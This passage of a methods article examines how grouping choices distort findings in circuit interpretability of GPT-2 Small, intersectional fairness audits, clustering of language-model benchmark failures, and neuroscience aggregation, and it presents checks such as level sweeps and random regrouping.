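| Early, not early | 5, 5 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| Late, not late | 2, 8 | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| "Somewhere in the network" | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The circuits are the same in every row. Merging categories can never raise the flip rate, because analyses that agreed before the merge still agree after it. Both two-way splits have the same number of categories, so the difference between 0.56 and 0.36 is a zoning effect, caused by where the split is made. Agreement is perfect in the last row, but the statement there gives no information.

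### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Ajay Mahale measured both quantities for circuits in GPT-2 Small, using the task of completing sentences like the one about John and Mary. The analyses differed in seven choices:

- the discovery method;
- the ablation method;
- the way of corrupting the prompts;
- the metric for judging a circuit;
- the threshold that determines its size;
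- the wording of the prompts;
- the random seed, which selects the sample of prompts.

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan of 18,480 analyses before running the main experiment. One of the seven discovery methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 analyses. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold, so the remaining 7,561 produced a statement.

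A fixed program, rather than a language model, wrote the statements. The main version was written for a person overseeing the system. It named the dominant layers (early, middle or late) and described the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed, depending on how many components it involved, which gave nine possible statements.

The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement was "early layers, distributed" (41.1%), followed by "late layers, sparse" (28.5%). These statements contradict each other, although they describe the same behaviour in the same model. The circuits differed even more, with the median pair sharing only 4% of their combined connections.

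Mahale proposes that a statement is fit for filing only if its modal share is at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share of dissenting analyses that the assessor will tolerate. The study set $\alpha$ at 5%, 10% and 20%, so the most lenient version requires a modal share of at least 80%.

Standardising one choice still left the flip rate above 50%. The rate fell to 59.4% when every comparison used the same metric, but only to 70.1% when the ablation method was fixed. Fixing the seed made almost no difference.

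### Vague agreement and precise disagreement

The program also wrote statements for people affected by a decision. These statements focus on the part of the input that the circuit used. It wrote both kinds at three levels of detail. With $k$ possible statements and many analyses, the flip rate cannot exceed about $1 - 1/k$. The table includes this limit.

| Reader and level of detail | Different statements | Flip rate | Ceiling | Modal share |
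|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person, coarse | 2 | 39.5% | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Affected person, medium | 4 | 66.0% | 75.0% | 48.8% |
| Affected person, fine | 8 | 67.4% | 87.5% | 47.9% |
| Overseer, coarse | 3 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 47.9% |
| Overseer, medium | 9 | 73.2% | 88.9% | 41.1% |
| Overseer, fine | 12 | 76.8% | 91.7% | 41.1% |

Even the coarsest statement, with only two possible versions, misses the 80% requirement. Coarser statements have lower flip rates, but much of the improvement comes from having fewer versions to disagree over. Every flip rate is between 77% and 88% of its ceiling, with no clear trend towards better agreement for coarser statements.

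The overseer's statement also depends on the cut-offs between sparse, moderate and distributed circuits. Mahale recalculated the flip rate with other cut-offs.

| How the statement describes circuit size | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Not at all (layers only) | 57.3% |
| Three equal groups | 70.2% |
| Original cut-offs, doubled | 72.3% |
| Original cut-offs | 73.2% |
| Original cut-offs, halved | 74.5% |
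| Tenths | 77.2% |

The flip rate depends more on whether the statement mentions size than on where the size boundaries lie. Leaving size out lowers the rate by 16 percentage points, while moving the cut-offs between the three size classes changes it by about four points at most.

A change of wording could easily make the layers-only statements meet the criterion. Of the 7,561 analyses, 47.9% pointed to the early layers, 43.6% to the late layers and 8.5% to the middle layers. If the program had merged "early" and "late" into "the behaviour does not depend mainly on the middle layers", the statement would have had a modal share of 91.5% and a flip rate of about 16%, so it would have passed at tolerances of both 10% and 20%. It would have passed only because the early-layer and late-layer accounts, which contradict each other, were counted as agreeing.

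A high modal share is therefore not enough to make a statement useful. Mahale fixed the program in advance to guard against convenient rewording, and the proposed protocol requires providers to publish their programs. To rule out convenient wording, a regulator would also have to set a minimum level of detail and make providers choose their wording before they see the results.

### How circuit size distorted the pooled results

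Depending on the analysis, the threshold rule selected a circuit of between 10 and 10,000 of the network's 32,491 connections. About a third of the circuits had 10 connections, and more than a quarter had 10,000.

Mahale compared the circuits with random circuits of the same sizes to test whether they were more consistent than chance. With all sizes pooled, the discovered circuits looked less consistent than the random ones, with a flip rate of 73% against 68%. Comparing only circuits of equal size reversed the result, with flip rates of 27% for the discovered circuits and 42% for the random ones.

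The reversal is possible because only about a fifth of all pairs consist of circuits of equal size. The study's figures imply that in the other four-fifths, the statements differed for about 85% of discovered pairs and 74% of random pairs. The pooled flip rates are weighted averages:

$$0.21 \times 0.27 + 0.79 \times 0.85 \approx 0.73$$

$$0.21 \times 0.42 + 0.79 \times 0.74 \approx 0.68$$

Of the discovered circuits, 74% of the sparse ones pointed to the late layers and 84% of the distributed ones to the early layers, so changing a circuit's size usually changed both parts of the statement. But random circuits with 1,000 or more connections involved every component in the network, so the program could describe them in only one way.

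The equal-size figures are averages over ten sizes, which obscures another reversal. At sizes up to 200 connections, discovered circuits had flip rates of 34% to 58%, and random ones 64% to 73%. From 500 to 2,000 connections, discovered circuits flipped more often than random ones, but mainly because the random ones could hardly differ at all. At 5,000 and 10,000 connections, neither kind flipped. Leaving out those two sizes raises the equal-size flip rate from 27% to about 45% for discovered circuits and from 42% to about 70% for random ones. Discovered circuits are still more consistent than random ones, but 27% understates how often analysts would disagree when the wording allows it.

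Holding circuit size constant reduced the flip rate more than standardising any of the seven choices. Nobody had planned to do this, because circuit size was a result of the analysis, not one of its settings. The same problem can arise in any multiverse analysis that selects objects of different sizes, such as clusters of neurons. Mahale recommends reporting every pooled figure with its breakdown.

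The study attributes 79% of the variation in circuit size, on a logarithmic scale, to the combination of ablation method and corrupted prompts. Fixing either one alone lowered the flip rate by only two or three percentage points. Because circuit size is important, fixing both together might lower the rate considerably more, but the study did not test this.

### What the percentages depend on

The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared. Larger models have more components, which could make the statements more or less consistent.

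The analyses that failed to produce a circuit were also unevenly distributed across metrics. Of the analyses that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing the circuit damages the model's output, 99.7% produced a statement. Only 22% did so for sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the statements instead of the planned 25%. The choice of metric affects the statement more than any other choice, so a balanced set could have had a different modal share and perhaps a different most common statement.

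A modal share describes a list of analyses that someone compiled. Even without discards, a share of 41% would not mean that the statement has a 41% chance of being true, or that 41% of real analysts would write it. In the example with ten analyses, adding 15 near-copies of those that point to the early layers would raise the modal share from 50% to 80%, enough to pass the lenient criterion. Simonsohn and colleagues exclude redundant analyses, but they acknowledge that competent researchers often disagree about which analyses belong on the list.

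### Whether the circuits do the same thing

These disagreements might matter less if the circuits were interchangeable, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for circuits extracted with different words. Analysts would then be describing different parts of the network that can do the same job.

Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits gave right answers to the same prompts. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

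$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two circuits' errors were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. It was 0.015, which implies that chance alone would produce almost all of the 60%. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

Different tasks could explain the conflict, since Bayat Makou and colleagues studied copying and subject-verb agreement in Pythia models. They cite Franco and colleagues, who found different circuits for different templates of the John and Mary sentences, so that task may involve several mechanisms. But fixing the prompt wording lowered Mahale's flip rate by less than one percentage point, so templates are unlikely to be the main cause. Neither study ran the other's task, so other effects of the task remain possible.

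Circuit quality is a stronger candidate. Mahale's smallest circuits, a third of the total, were right on only 51% of prompts. If a right answer means preferring the correct name to the other one, that is barely better than chance, and two circuits that answer at random will have a kappa of about zero. The copying circuits, by contrast, kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy in every model above 70m. Bayat Makou and colleagues also tried EAP-IG, a faster method from the same family as those in Mahale's study. In models larger than 160m, its circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%.

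Poor circuits cannot be the whole explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where circuits were right on about 95% of prompts and agreed on 92%. But at such high accuracy, kappa depends almost entirely on whether a few errors coincide. If two circuits each answer 95 of 100 prompts correctly and make their five errors on different prompts, they agree on 90 prompts, slightly fewer than the 90.5 expected by chance, so kappa is about −0.05. If they made their errors on the same five prompts, kappa would be 1.

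The copying experiments instead tested whether a circuit stays accurate on words from another frequency band. Two circuits can both pass that test and still fail on different prompts, so the larger circuits in Mahale's study could be interchangeable in accuracy while having a kappa near zero.

There may also be a technical cause. Kappa is meaningful only if both circuits answered the same prompts, and in Mahale's study the seed determined which prompts each analysis sampled. If the comparison paired answers from different samples, kappa would be close to zero regardless of how the circuits behaved.

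Circuit quality and the choice of measure probably explain more of the conflict than the task does. A better test would use only accurate circuits from Mahale's analyses, score them on the same prompts, and report both accuracy and agreement. But even if those circuits proved interchangeable, the audit statements would still conflict. It would be misleading to say that a behaviour depends mainly on the early layers if equally good circuits existed in the late layers.

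## Dividing people, tasks and failures into groups

Most audits test a model's behaviour rather than its circuits and report the results by group, such as the share of women who get a loan or the share of geometry questions answered correctly. A good average across a broad group can hide a serious failure, while narrow groups contain so few cases that chance alone produces large gaps between them.

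### What broad groups hide

Suppose a bank's classifier decides 400 loan applications, 100 from each combination of sex and race. The table shows how many it approves.

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White applicants | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| All applicants | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The approval rate is 50% for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants, so an auditor who checks sex and race separately finds no disparity. But the rate for each combination of sex and race is either 30% or 70%. Kearns and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2018 and called it fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

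Their solution was to check every subgroup that the protected attributes can define. As Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, explain, each subgroup $S$ gets the score

$$P(S)\cdot\bigl|P(\text{approve}) - P(\text{approve}\mid S)\bigr|$$

and the classifier passes if no subgroup scores above a chosen limit. In the example, all four combinations score 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The factor $P(S)$, the subgroup's share of the population, keeps tiny groups with unreliable rates from dominating the audit. But it also shrinks real harm to them. If the bank refused every applicant from a group that made up 1% of the population, that group would score only about 0.005. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, quote this objection from a survey by Gohar and Cheng.

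The number of subgroups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Five attributes with four values each, any of which the auditor may ignore, define 3,124 groups. Němeček and colleagues therefore use an optimisation program that finds the highest-scoring group without listing them all. They also prove that this group has the largest difference between its share of approved applicants and its share of refused applicants. In the example, Black women make up 35% of approved applicants and 15% of refused ones.

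An auditor can compare a model's results by sex or race only if someone has recorded them. In 2020 Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described hidden stratification in medical imaging, where a model with high overall accuracy fails on a clinically important subset of cases. If most X-rays of collapsed lungs show the tube doctors inserted to treat the condition, a classifier could score well by recognising the tube and still miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. If the labels distinguish only "collapsed lung" from "normal", breaking down the results by label won't reveal this failure.

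Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, looked for such failures by combining demographic groups with visual conditions such as lighting and image quality. They tested networks that classify the gender of faces in photographs. On one dataset, a network was 92.3% accurate overall and 86.6% accurate on brightly lit images, its worst single visual condition. It was 65.9% accurate on the worst combination of demographic group and visual condition.

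Aslam and colleagues do not give the size of that group, but 29 correct answers out of 44 would give the reported accuracy of 65.91%. If the group did contain 44 images, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 80%. Chance would still be unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a group of 44 with a true accuracy of 92.3% would score this low less than once in a million times. Small changes would be harder to interpret. Training that concentrates on the worst-performing groups raised the worst accuracy to 72.7%, which in a group of 44 means three more correct images. It also reduced the gap between overall and worst-group accuracy from 26.4 to 16.7 points, but nearly a third of this reduction came from a fall in overall accuracy.

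### What narrow groups invent

Splitting groups further cannot reduce the largest gap between them. A group's rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates, so at least one subgroup has a rate at least as high as the group's, and at least one has a rate at least as low. The highest and lowest subgroup rates are therefore at least as far apart as the highest and lowest group rates. An auditor learns little just from finding a larger gap between combinations of sex and race than between the sexes.

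Chance widens the gap further. If two groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ people have true accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the difference between their measured accuracies is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

For two groups of 20 with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the gap is about 13 percentage points, so a gap of up to 25 points would not be surprising. An auditor who compares the best and worst of many groups should expect an even larger gap. The table shows the average gap for three ways of dividing the same 1,000 people, when the model's true accuracy is 80% for all of them.

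| Groups | People per group | Average gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.39 |

With 50 groups, measured accuracy is typically about 97% for the best group and about 58% for the worst, even though the model is equally accurate for all of them. This gap is a scale effect with the same cause as the spurious calibration error that narrow bins produce.

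To test audit methods, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and built disparities into the data. They measured the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of two gaps between groups: the gap in the true-positive rate (the share of sick patients the model flags) and the gap in the false-positive rate (the share of healthy patients it flags).

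The largest difference in true-positive rate, averaging 0.70 across diseases, was between combinations of race and insurance. But there were 14 of these combinations, and the smallest groups in the intersectional comparisons had only 30 to 45 patients. On average, about three patients in the smallest race-insurance group had a given disease. With only three, the true-positive rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. By Roy and colleagues' formula, a gap would have to reach 1.02 for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and no gap can exceed 1. They had planned significance tests only for single attributes, so they did not test this difference or present it as a finding. Some of the 0.70 is probably real, since insurance alone gave a significant difference of 0.51 and splitting groups further cannot reduce the largest difference.

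Even among the 15 single attributes, an attribute's average gap only weakly predicted the number of diseases in which it was significant (rank correlation 0.56). Race had a gap of 0.27 but was significant in only 11 diseases, while food security had a gap of 0.19 and was significant in all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine sick patients, compared with 123 in the smaller food-security group. Dividing each gap by the smallest gap the test could reliably detect raised the correlation to 0.78.

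This detection limit is only a rough guide. Twelve of the 15 attributes had gaps below their own limits, yet seven of those 12 were significant in all 16 diseases. The limit still helps interpret negative results. Age had a gap of 0.11 and was never significant, but its limit was 0.33, so the audit could not rule out a substantial disparity.

### Three ways to allow for group size

Ferrara and colleagues replace a fixed threshold, such as "flag any gap above 10 points", with a test that adapts to the size of the group. The auditor counts the favourable and unfavourable decisions inside the group and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses the standard error to calculate a 95% interval for the gap. Otherwise, the auditor adds 1 to each count and draws thousands of sets of underlying rates that are consistent with the data. The middle 95% of the resulting gaps forms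 the interval. In either case, the auditor flags the group if the interval excludes zero.

This lets an auditor calculate the smallest group worth testing. If the classifier rejects 30% of the population, a group of ten needs at least six rejections to be flagged. If it rejects 90%, even a group with no approvals needs at least 35 members to be flagged, because 35 rejections in a row would occur 2.5% of the time under equal treatment. The test flags very small groups somewhat too often. If everyone's true rejection rate is 30%, a group of ten has six or more rejections 4.7% of the time, nearly double the intended 2.5%.

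Ferrara and colleagues compared a fixed threshold of 10 points with an adaptive test on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, by retraining and testing a classifier on 20 random splits of the data. The fixed threshold flagged one small group in about half of the splits, while the adaptive test gave the same result every time. Consistency alone is weak evidence for a test, because a test that could never flag a small group would also be consistent. Stronger evidence comes from a dataset on income, where the adaptive test flagged a large group whose gap was real but below the threshold.

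An audit of many groups also needs a correction for the number of tests. Fifty tests at the 5% level produce 2.5 false alarms on average when no disparity exists. Roy and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results.

A yes-or-no test discards the size of the gap. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) instead counts only the part of a gap that sampling noise cannot explain. The auditor calculates a 95% interval for the gap and takes the distance from zero to the interval's nearest end, or zero if the interval includes zero. A gap of 0.30 with an interval from 0.08 to 0.52 therefore counts as 0.08.

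Partial pooling, a standard statistical method, estimates each group's rate by combining its own data with the average over all groups. The group's own rate gets the weight

$$w = \frac{n}{n + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

and the overall average gets the rest. Here $n$ is the size of the group, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of individual outcomes and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true rates between groups. To estimate $\tau^2$, the analyst takes the variance of the measured rates and subtracts the part that chance would produce, which is $\sigma^2/n$ for groups of equal size. In the example of 50 groups of 20, chance accounts for all the variance, so $\tau^2$ is about zero and every group gets an estimate close to 80%.

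The next table applies these methods to three groups when the approval rate elsewhere is 80%. It uses the ordinary formula for the intervals and assumes that true rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of 5 points, which makes $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ equal to 64.

| Group | Measured gap | 95% interval | Gap beyond noise | Gap after partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people, 50% approved | 0.30 | 0.08 to 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
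| 20 people, 65% approved | 0.15 | −0.06 to 0.36 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 500 people, 70% approved | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The group of 500 has the smallest measured gap but the largest gap after partial pooling. The gap beyond noise is a cautious lower estimate, while partial pooling gives a best guess, so groups can rank differently on the two estimates.

### The cost for small groups

All three methods protect against false alarms by requiring more evidence from small groups, so real harm to a small group may go uncertified. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60%, an auditor needs about 80 people in each group. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,100. Partial pooling can also understate real harm. If the true gap for the group of 20 with a 50% approval rate is 30 points, the pooled estimate is only 7.

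The choice of groups can also make a disparity disappear. Suppose an auditor divides the group of 500 into 25 groups of 20, each with an approval rate of 70%. Every interval now includes zero, so the gap beyond noise falls from 0.06 to 0 in each group and on average, although the same people received the same decisions. Dividing groups further cannot lower the largest measured gap, but it can lower the gap beyond noise. A company that wants to pass an audit might therefore prefer broad groups if the audit uses the largest measured gap, and narrow groups if it uses the gap beyond noise.

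*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* also proposes a training method that penalises a model mainly for disparities that exceed the noise. On a German credit dataset with 500 training examples and 32 subgroups, almost no disparity was certifiable. The method left the model's prediction error at about 0.53, while a version that penalised every disparity raised it to 0.69. That is the error of a model that gives every applicant a 50% chance, so penalising disparities that could not be distinguished from noise had made the model almost useless. The paper acknowledges that if some of those disparities were real, its method would have done little to reduce them.

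An auditor can reduce this problem by checking whether the interval excludes a gap large enough to be unacceptable, rather than whether it excludes zero. For the group with a 65% approval rate, the interval extends to 0.36, so the auditor cannot rule out a large disparity. Roy and colleagues likewise recommend reporting the number of cases and the detection limit next to every gap, because finding no disparity can mean either that none exists or that the audit could not have detected one.

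### Whether equal performance means fairness

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness, even with unlimited, representative data and the best possible model.

Suppose patients have either a 10% or a 60% risk of a disease, and a model predicts each patient's risk exactly. Doctors treat anyone with a risk above 50%. In group A, 80% of patients have a 10% risk, compared with 20% in group B.

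| | Accuracy | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 84% | 60% | 10% |
| Group B | 66% | 96% | 64% |

The equalized odds difference is 0.54, about as large as the one for insurance in the simulated clinical audit. Yet the model treats two patients with the same risk identically, and no model could predict better from the same information. The gaps arise because the groups contain different mixes of patients. Equalizing the false-positive rates would require treating patients with the same risk differently or making the predictions worse. Conversely, an easier mix of patients in one group can hide worse treatment of that group within each patient type, as in Simpson's paradox.

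To separate these cases, Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with a reweighted version of the whole population. The auditor chooses a variable, such as patients' characteristics, and weights the population so that this variable has the same distribution as in the group. In the example, giving low-risk patients 20% of the weight and high-risk patients 80% produces an accuracy of 66%, the same as in group B, so the mix of patients explains the whole gap.

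Choosing that variable requires an assumption about what causes the data to differ between groups:

- If patients' characteristics determine their risk in the same way in every group, the auditor should match on those characteristics.
- If the disease is more common in one group but produces the same symptoms everywhere, the auditor should match on who has the disease. This works only if the model does not use group membership.
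- If an unmeasured cause, such as pollution, raises the risk in one group, neither kind of match will generally explain the gap.

If a gap between groups remains after matching people on characteristics, group membership carries information about the outcome that those characteristics miss. Pfohl and colleagues found more evidence of this in US census data when models predicted public health insurance enrolment than when they predicted income. Adding race and ethnicity improved the insurance predictions for nearly all groups.

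Controlled comparisons can also make a bad model look acceptable. If a model ignores group membership and patients with the same characteristics have the same risk in every group, matching on those characteristics removes the gap between groups, however poor the model is. The comparison also shows no difference when the characteristics almost identify the group, because the reweighted population then consists mostly of the group itself. Controlling for more detail in effect makes the groups finer, and can leave no distinct population to compare the group with.

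Matching cannot repair biased data either. If doctors often fail to diagnose a disease in group B, a model that predicts their diagnoses well will underestimate that group's risk, and the evaluation data will have the same flaw. Even accurate predictions may be unfair if injustice caused the difference in outcomes. Pfohl and colleagues therefore limit their argument to cases where predicting accurately for every group serves the fairness goal, and they recommend controlled comparisons alongside ordinary breakdowns. That seems right, because the breakdown shows who bears the errors and the controlled comparison helps to explain why.

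### Groups that the auditor discovers

Auditors of language models often have no list of groups to start from. They may have thousands of failed tasks or millions of conversations and want to know what kinds there are. A common procedure starts by converting each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar items close together. A clustering algorithm then groups nearby items, and a language model reads a few examples from each cluster and writes a label.

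In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) applied this procedure to 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks that 18 models had attempted. Saban kept the 1,253 tasks on which at least one of four leading models failed. Each task's embedding combined the meaning of its text with a record of which models had passed it. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense regions and leaves out isolated items as noise. Saban set the minimum cluster size at ten tasks and split any cluster of more than 200.

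The number of clusters depended on how much weight the embedding gave to the text relative to the pass-fail record. Saban chose a version that did not have the highest silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are.

| Weight on the text | Clusters | Tasks left out as noise | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 (chosen) | 25 | 3.0% | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 23.7% | 0.28 |
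| 0.5 | 12 | 26.2% | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 16.4% | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 15 | 45.2% | 0.09 |

The number of clusters also depended on how missing data were filled in, as 55% of the pass-fail entries were absent. Filling each gap with the model's average result gave 25 clusters, while filling it with zero gave ten. With either method, tasks missing results from the same models get identical values for those models, which makes the tasks look more alike. This may partly explain why some clusters combine programming tasks with knowledge questions, a pattern that Saban attributes to shared failures.

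Saban used a permutation test to check whether the clusters were real, comparing the data with shuffled copies that kept each model's overall pass rate but mixed up which tasks it had passed. In a rerun that produced 23 clusters, the silhouette score was 0.14. The 1,000 shuffled copies averaged −0.09, and none reached 0.14.

This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Saban kept the original cluster labels instead of clustering each shuffled copy again. Those labels had been fitted to the real data, so they were bound to fit shuffled data worse. Points spread evenly along a line have no clusters, but they would pass the same test. Cutting the line in half gives two groups with a high silhouette score, and shuffling the points between the labels removes that high score. The test does show that the models' failures are related, but differences in task difficulty alone could cause that.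 The leading models used to select the tasks all failed on the same 836 of the 1,253.

The largest cluster had 278 tasks, or 22% of the total, and Saban's rule split it in two. In a check on an earlier version with 15 clusters, another language model judged whether sampled tasks matched their cluster's label. It found a match for 93% of tasks in the arithmetic clusters but only 30% in the parts of the largest cluster, so the largest category of failures was also one of the least meaningful.

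Saban also grouped 363 multi-turn conversations by which of five models had failed on them, and obtained six clusters with a silhouette score of 0.92. But five pass-fail results allow only 32 different patterns, and conversations with the same pattern are at distance zero from each other, so a high score was almost inevitable. Nearly half of the conversations were in one cluster, in which all five models failed.

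The clusters are useful for choosing what to test. A sample of 50 tasks spread across them recovered the order of a new model's weaknesses with a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.34 for a random sample and 0.64 for a sample spread across benchmarks. But with 100 tasks, the sample spread across benchmarks did slightly better. Weaknesses were measured as failure rates on these same clusters, so the result does not show that another set of clusters would be less useful.

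Selecting tasks by their outcomes also distorts comparisons between models. Claude Sonnet failed 36% of all tasks but 77% of the selected ones, because the tasks were selected partly based on its failures. Llama 3 70B's failures were not used in the selection, and it failed only 44% of the selected tasks on which it had results. An auditor who compared the 77% and 44% rates would wrongly conclude that Llama was much stronger.

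### Grouping failures by their cause

Two models can fail the same question for different reasons. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model write a short label describing the first major error in each wrong answer. The model then read the labels in batches, proposing categories and revising them with each new batch. After assigning every error to a category, it could repeat the process within each category. The analyst chooses the number of levels or sets a threshold that ends the process earlier.

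The method produced 17 top-level categories from about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets, including logical reasoning errors, missing required elements and computation errors. A second model, given an error's assigned category and another picked at random, chose the assigned one 92% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, since a random alternative such as "unit conversion error" is often obviously wrong. It also does not show whether 17 categories are better than eight or 40.

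The boundaries between categories affect the conclusions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that about 44% of errors on three benchmarks meant to test knowledge and reasoning were mainly technical rather than failures of reasoning. They class counting errors as technical, but their definition of a counting error includes leaving out cases in combinatorial reasoning. Moving counting errors to the reasoning group would lower the 44% without changing the errors, the labels or the number of categories, which makes this a zoning effect.

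Another choice is to count only the first major error, so if a model misreads a question and then miscalculates, only the misreading is counted. Because the method groups only failures, its counts are not failure rates. A model can have many computation errors simply because it answered many questions that required computation.

An auditor can look at every level of a hierarchy, but someone still has to decide which levels to report. Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 mathematics questions correctly, and the auditor reports any category with accuracy below 75% as a weakness.

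| Level | Category | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mathematics | 160 of 200 | 80% |
| 2 | Algebra | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| 2 | Geometry | 70 of 100 | 70% |
| 3 | Triangles | 51 of 60 | 85% |
| 3 | Circles | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |

The top level of the tree shows no weakness in the model, the second shows a weakness in geometry, and the third narrows it to circles. A developer who stopped at the second level might waste effort on triangles. The order of the divisions also matters. If the tree divided questions by answer format before topic, the 40 circle questions might end up in two branches of 20, and an auditor who required at least 30 questions per category would never see them as a group.

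A minimum cluster size has the same effect on conversations. Suppose 15 people in a million ask a chatbot for help with a chemical weapon, and the minimum is 50 conversations. The algorithm will either leave those 15 out as noise or place them in a larger cluster with a label such as "chemistry questions". Lowering the minimum could reveal them, but would also produce many small clusters by chance.

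## How to check that a finding survives a different grouping

Analysts have to group their data, but they can test how much a finding depends on the groups they chose. Six checks cover most of the ways a grouping can mislead. Each can expose problems that the others miss, but a finding can pass any one of them and still be misleading.

### Sweeping the level

The simplest check is to repeat the analysis at many aggregation levels and report every result, usually as a curve. This shows whether the finding exists only at the level the analyst happened to use. (A sweep varies one choice, while a multiverse analysis varies all of them together.)

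Geographers recommend sweeps but rarely carry them out. Tuson and colleagues cite a review in which only about 1% of publications using spatially grouped data acknowledged that the grouping could affect the results. They also compared estimates for areas of many sizes and shapes in four examples, including the relation between deprivation and crime in London. The largest estimate exceeded the smallest by between 20% and 113%, depending on the example. But the estimates followed a fairly smooth curve as the areas grew, so readers can use the whole curve to predict roughly how another level would change the result.

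A sweep tests only the choice it varies, so a smooth curve can still mislead. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement effects on critical scaling in neural systems*, simulated 1,024 neurons and repeatedly merged those with the most similar activity. The variance of a merged cluster grew with its size $K$ as $K^\alpha$, and this formula fitted almost perfectly whatever the width of the time bins used to count spikes. But $\alpha$ rose from 1.32 to 1.51 as the bins widened, even though the neurons behaved identically. Someone who varied only the cluster size could mistake $\alpha$ for a property of the neurons alone.

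Sampling can also produce a curve. *Structure is in the zoom* (Amin, 2026) estimates how many dimensions the activity of 11,311 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex occupied while the mouse watched moving stripes. This number grows with the sample, and neuroscientists often treat its slope on logarithmic scales as a property of the brain. Amin enlarged the sample in three ways and compared each slope with the slope for random subsets of the same sizes.

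| What Amin added | Slope | Slope for random subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Random stimuli | 0.253 | 0.233 |
| Directions of motion, in order | 0.305 | 0.065 |
| Neighbouring neurons | 0.346 | 0.342 |

The steepest slope is almost entirely an effect of sample size. Much structure beyond that appeared only when the directions were added in order. A sweep is therefore more informative with a second curve that shows the results for random groups of the same sizes.

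### Regrouping at random

To test for a zoning effect, the analyst keeps the number of groups fixed and moves their boundaries at random. The new groups should still be reasonable, which for maps means merging only neighbouring areas.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty in the effects of the modifiable areal unit problem*, randomly grouped a grid of 1,024 squares into larger zones. To make 64 zones, for example, they picked 64 squares at random as seeds. In each round they added a randomly chosen neighbour, or occasionally none, to each growing zone, until no squares were left. Squares that touched a zone on several sides were more likely to join it, which kept the zones compact. They made 1,000 maps at each of ten levels, from 896 zones down to 16. Differences between levels show the scale effect, and the spread of the 1,000 results at one level shows the zoning effect. The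 variance of the data showed a strong scale effect but usually only a weak zoning effect, except when neighbouring squares had extremely similar values.

The same procedure can work for latents if the analyst first links each latent to the ones with the most similar directions.

Zoning effects can be large in real data. Tuson and colleagues drew 100 maps that each divided Perth into areas of about 10,000 people, and marked the areas with unusually many emergency mental health visits. A neighbourhood inside a marked area on one map had only a 65% chance of being inside one on another map. The figure was also 65% for crime in London, and 74% for low incomes in Georgia.

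A cruder version keeps only the group sizes and ignores similarity, to test whether the grouping matters at all. Levinson used randomly formed clusters in this way when looking for triangle-shaped clusters of latents. In one test, Levinson tried to steer the model's text towards a corner of each shape, and a language model judged whether the text matched that corner's label. Eight real clusters qualified for the test and scored between 0.12 and 0.42. The three random clusters scored between 0.15 and 0.36, and the best of them beat seven of the eight real ones, so the real clusters' positive scores were weaker evidence than they would have seemed alone.

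Comparing a grouping with random groups can show that it captures real structure, but not what that structure is. *Place-cell heterogeneity underlies power-laws in hippocampal activity* (2025) reports that repeatedly pairing the most correlated neurons in a mouse's hippocampus produced regular power laws, while pairing neurons at random gave very different exponents. The paper explains this result without assuming that the neurons coordinate with each other. In its model, each neuron responds independently to the animal's location, and the neurons differ in which places they respond to.

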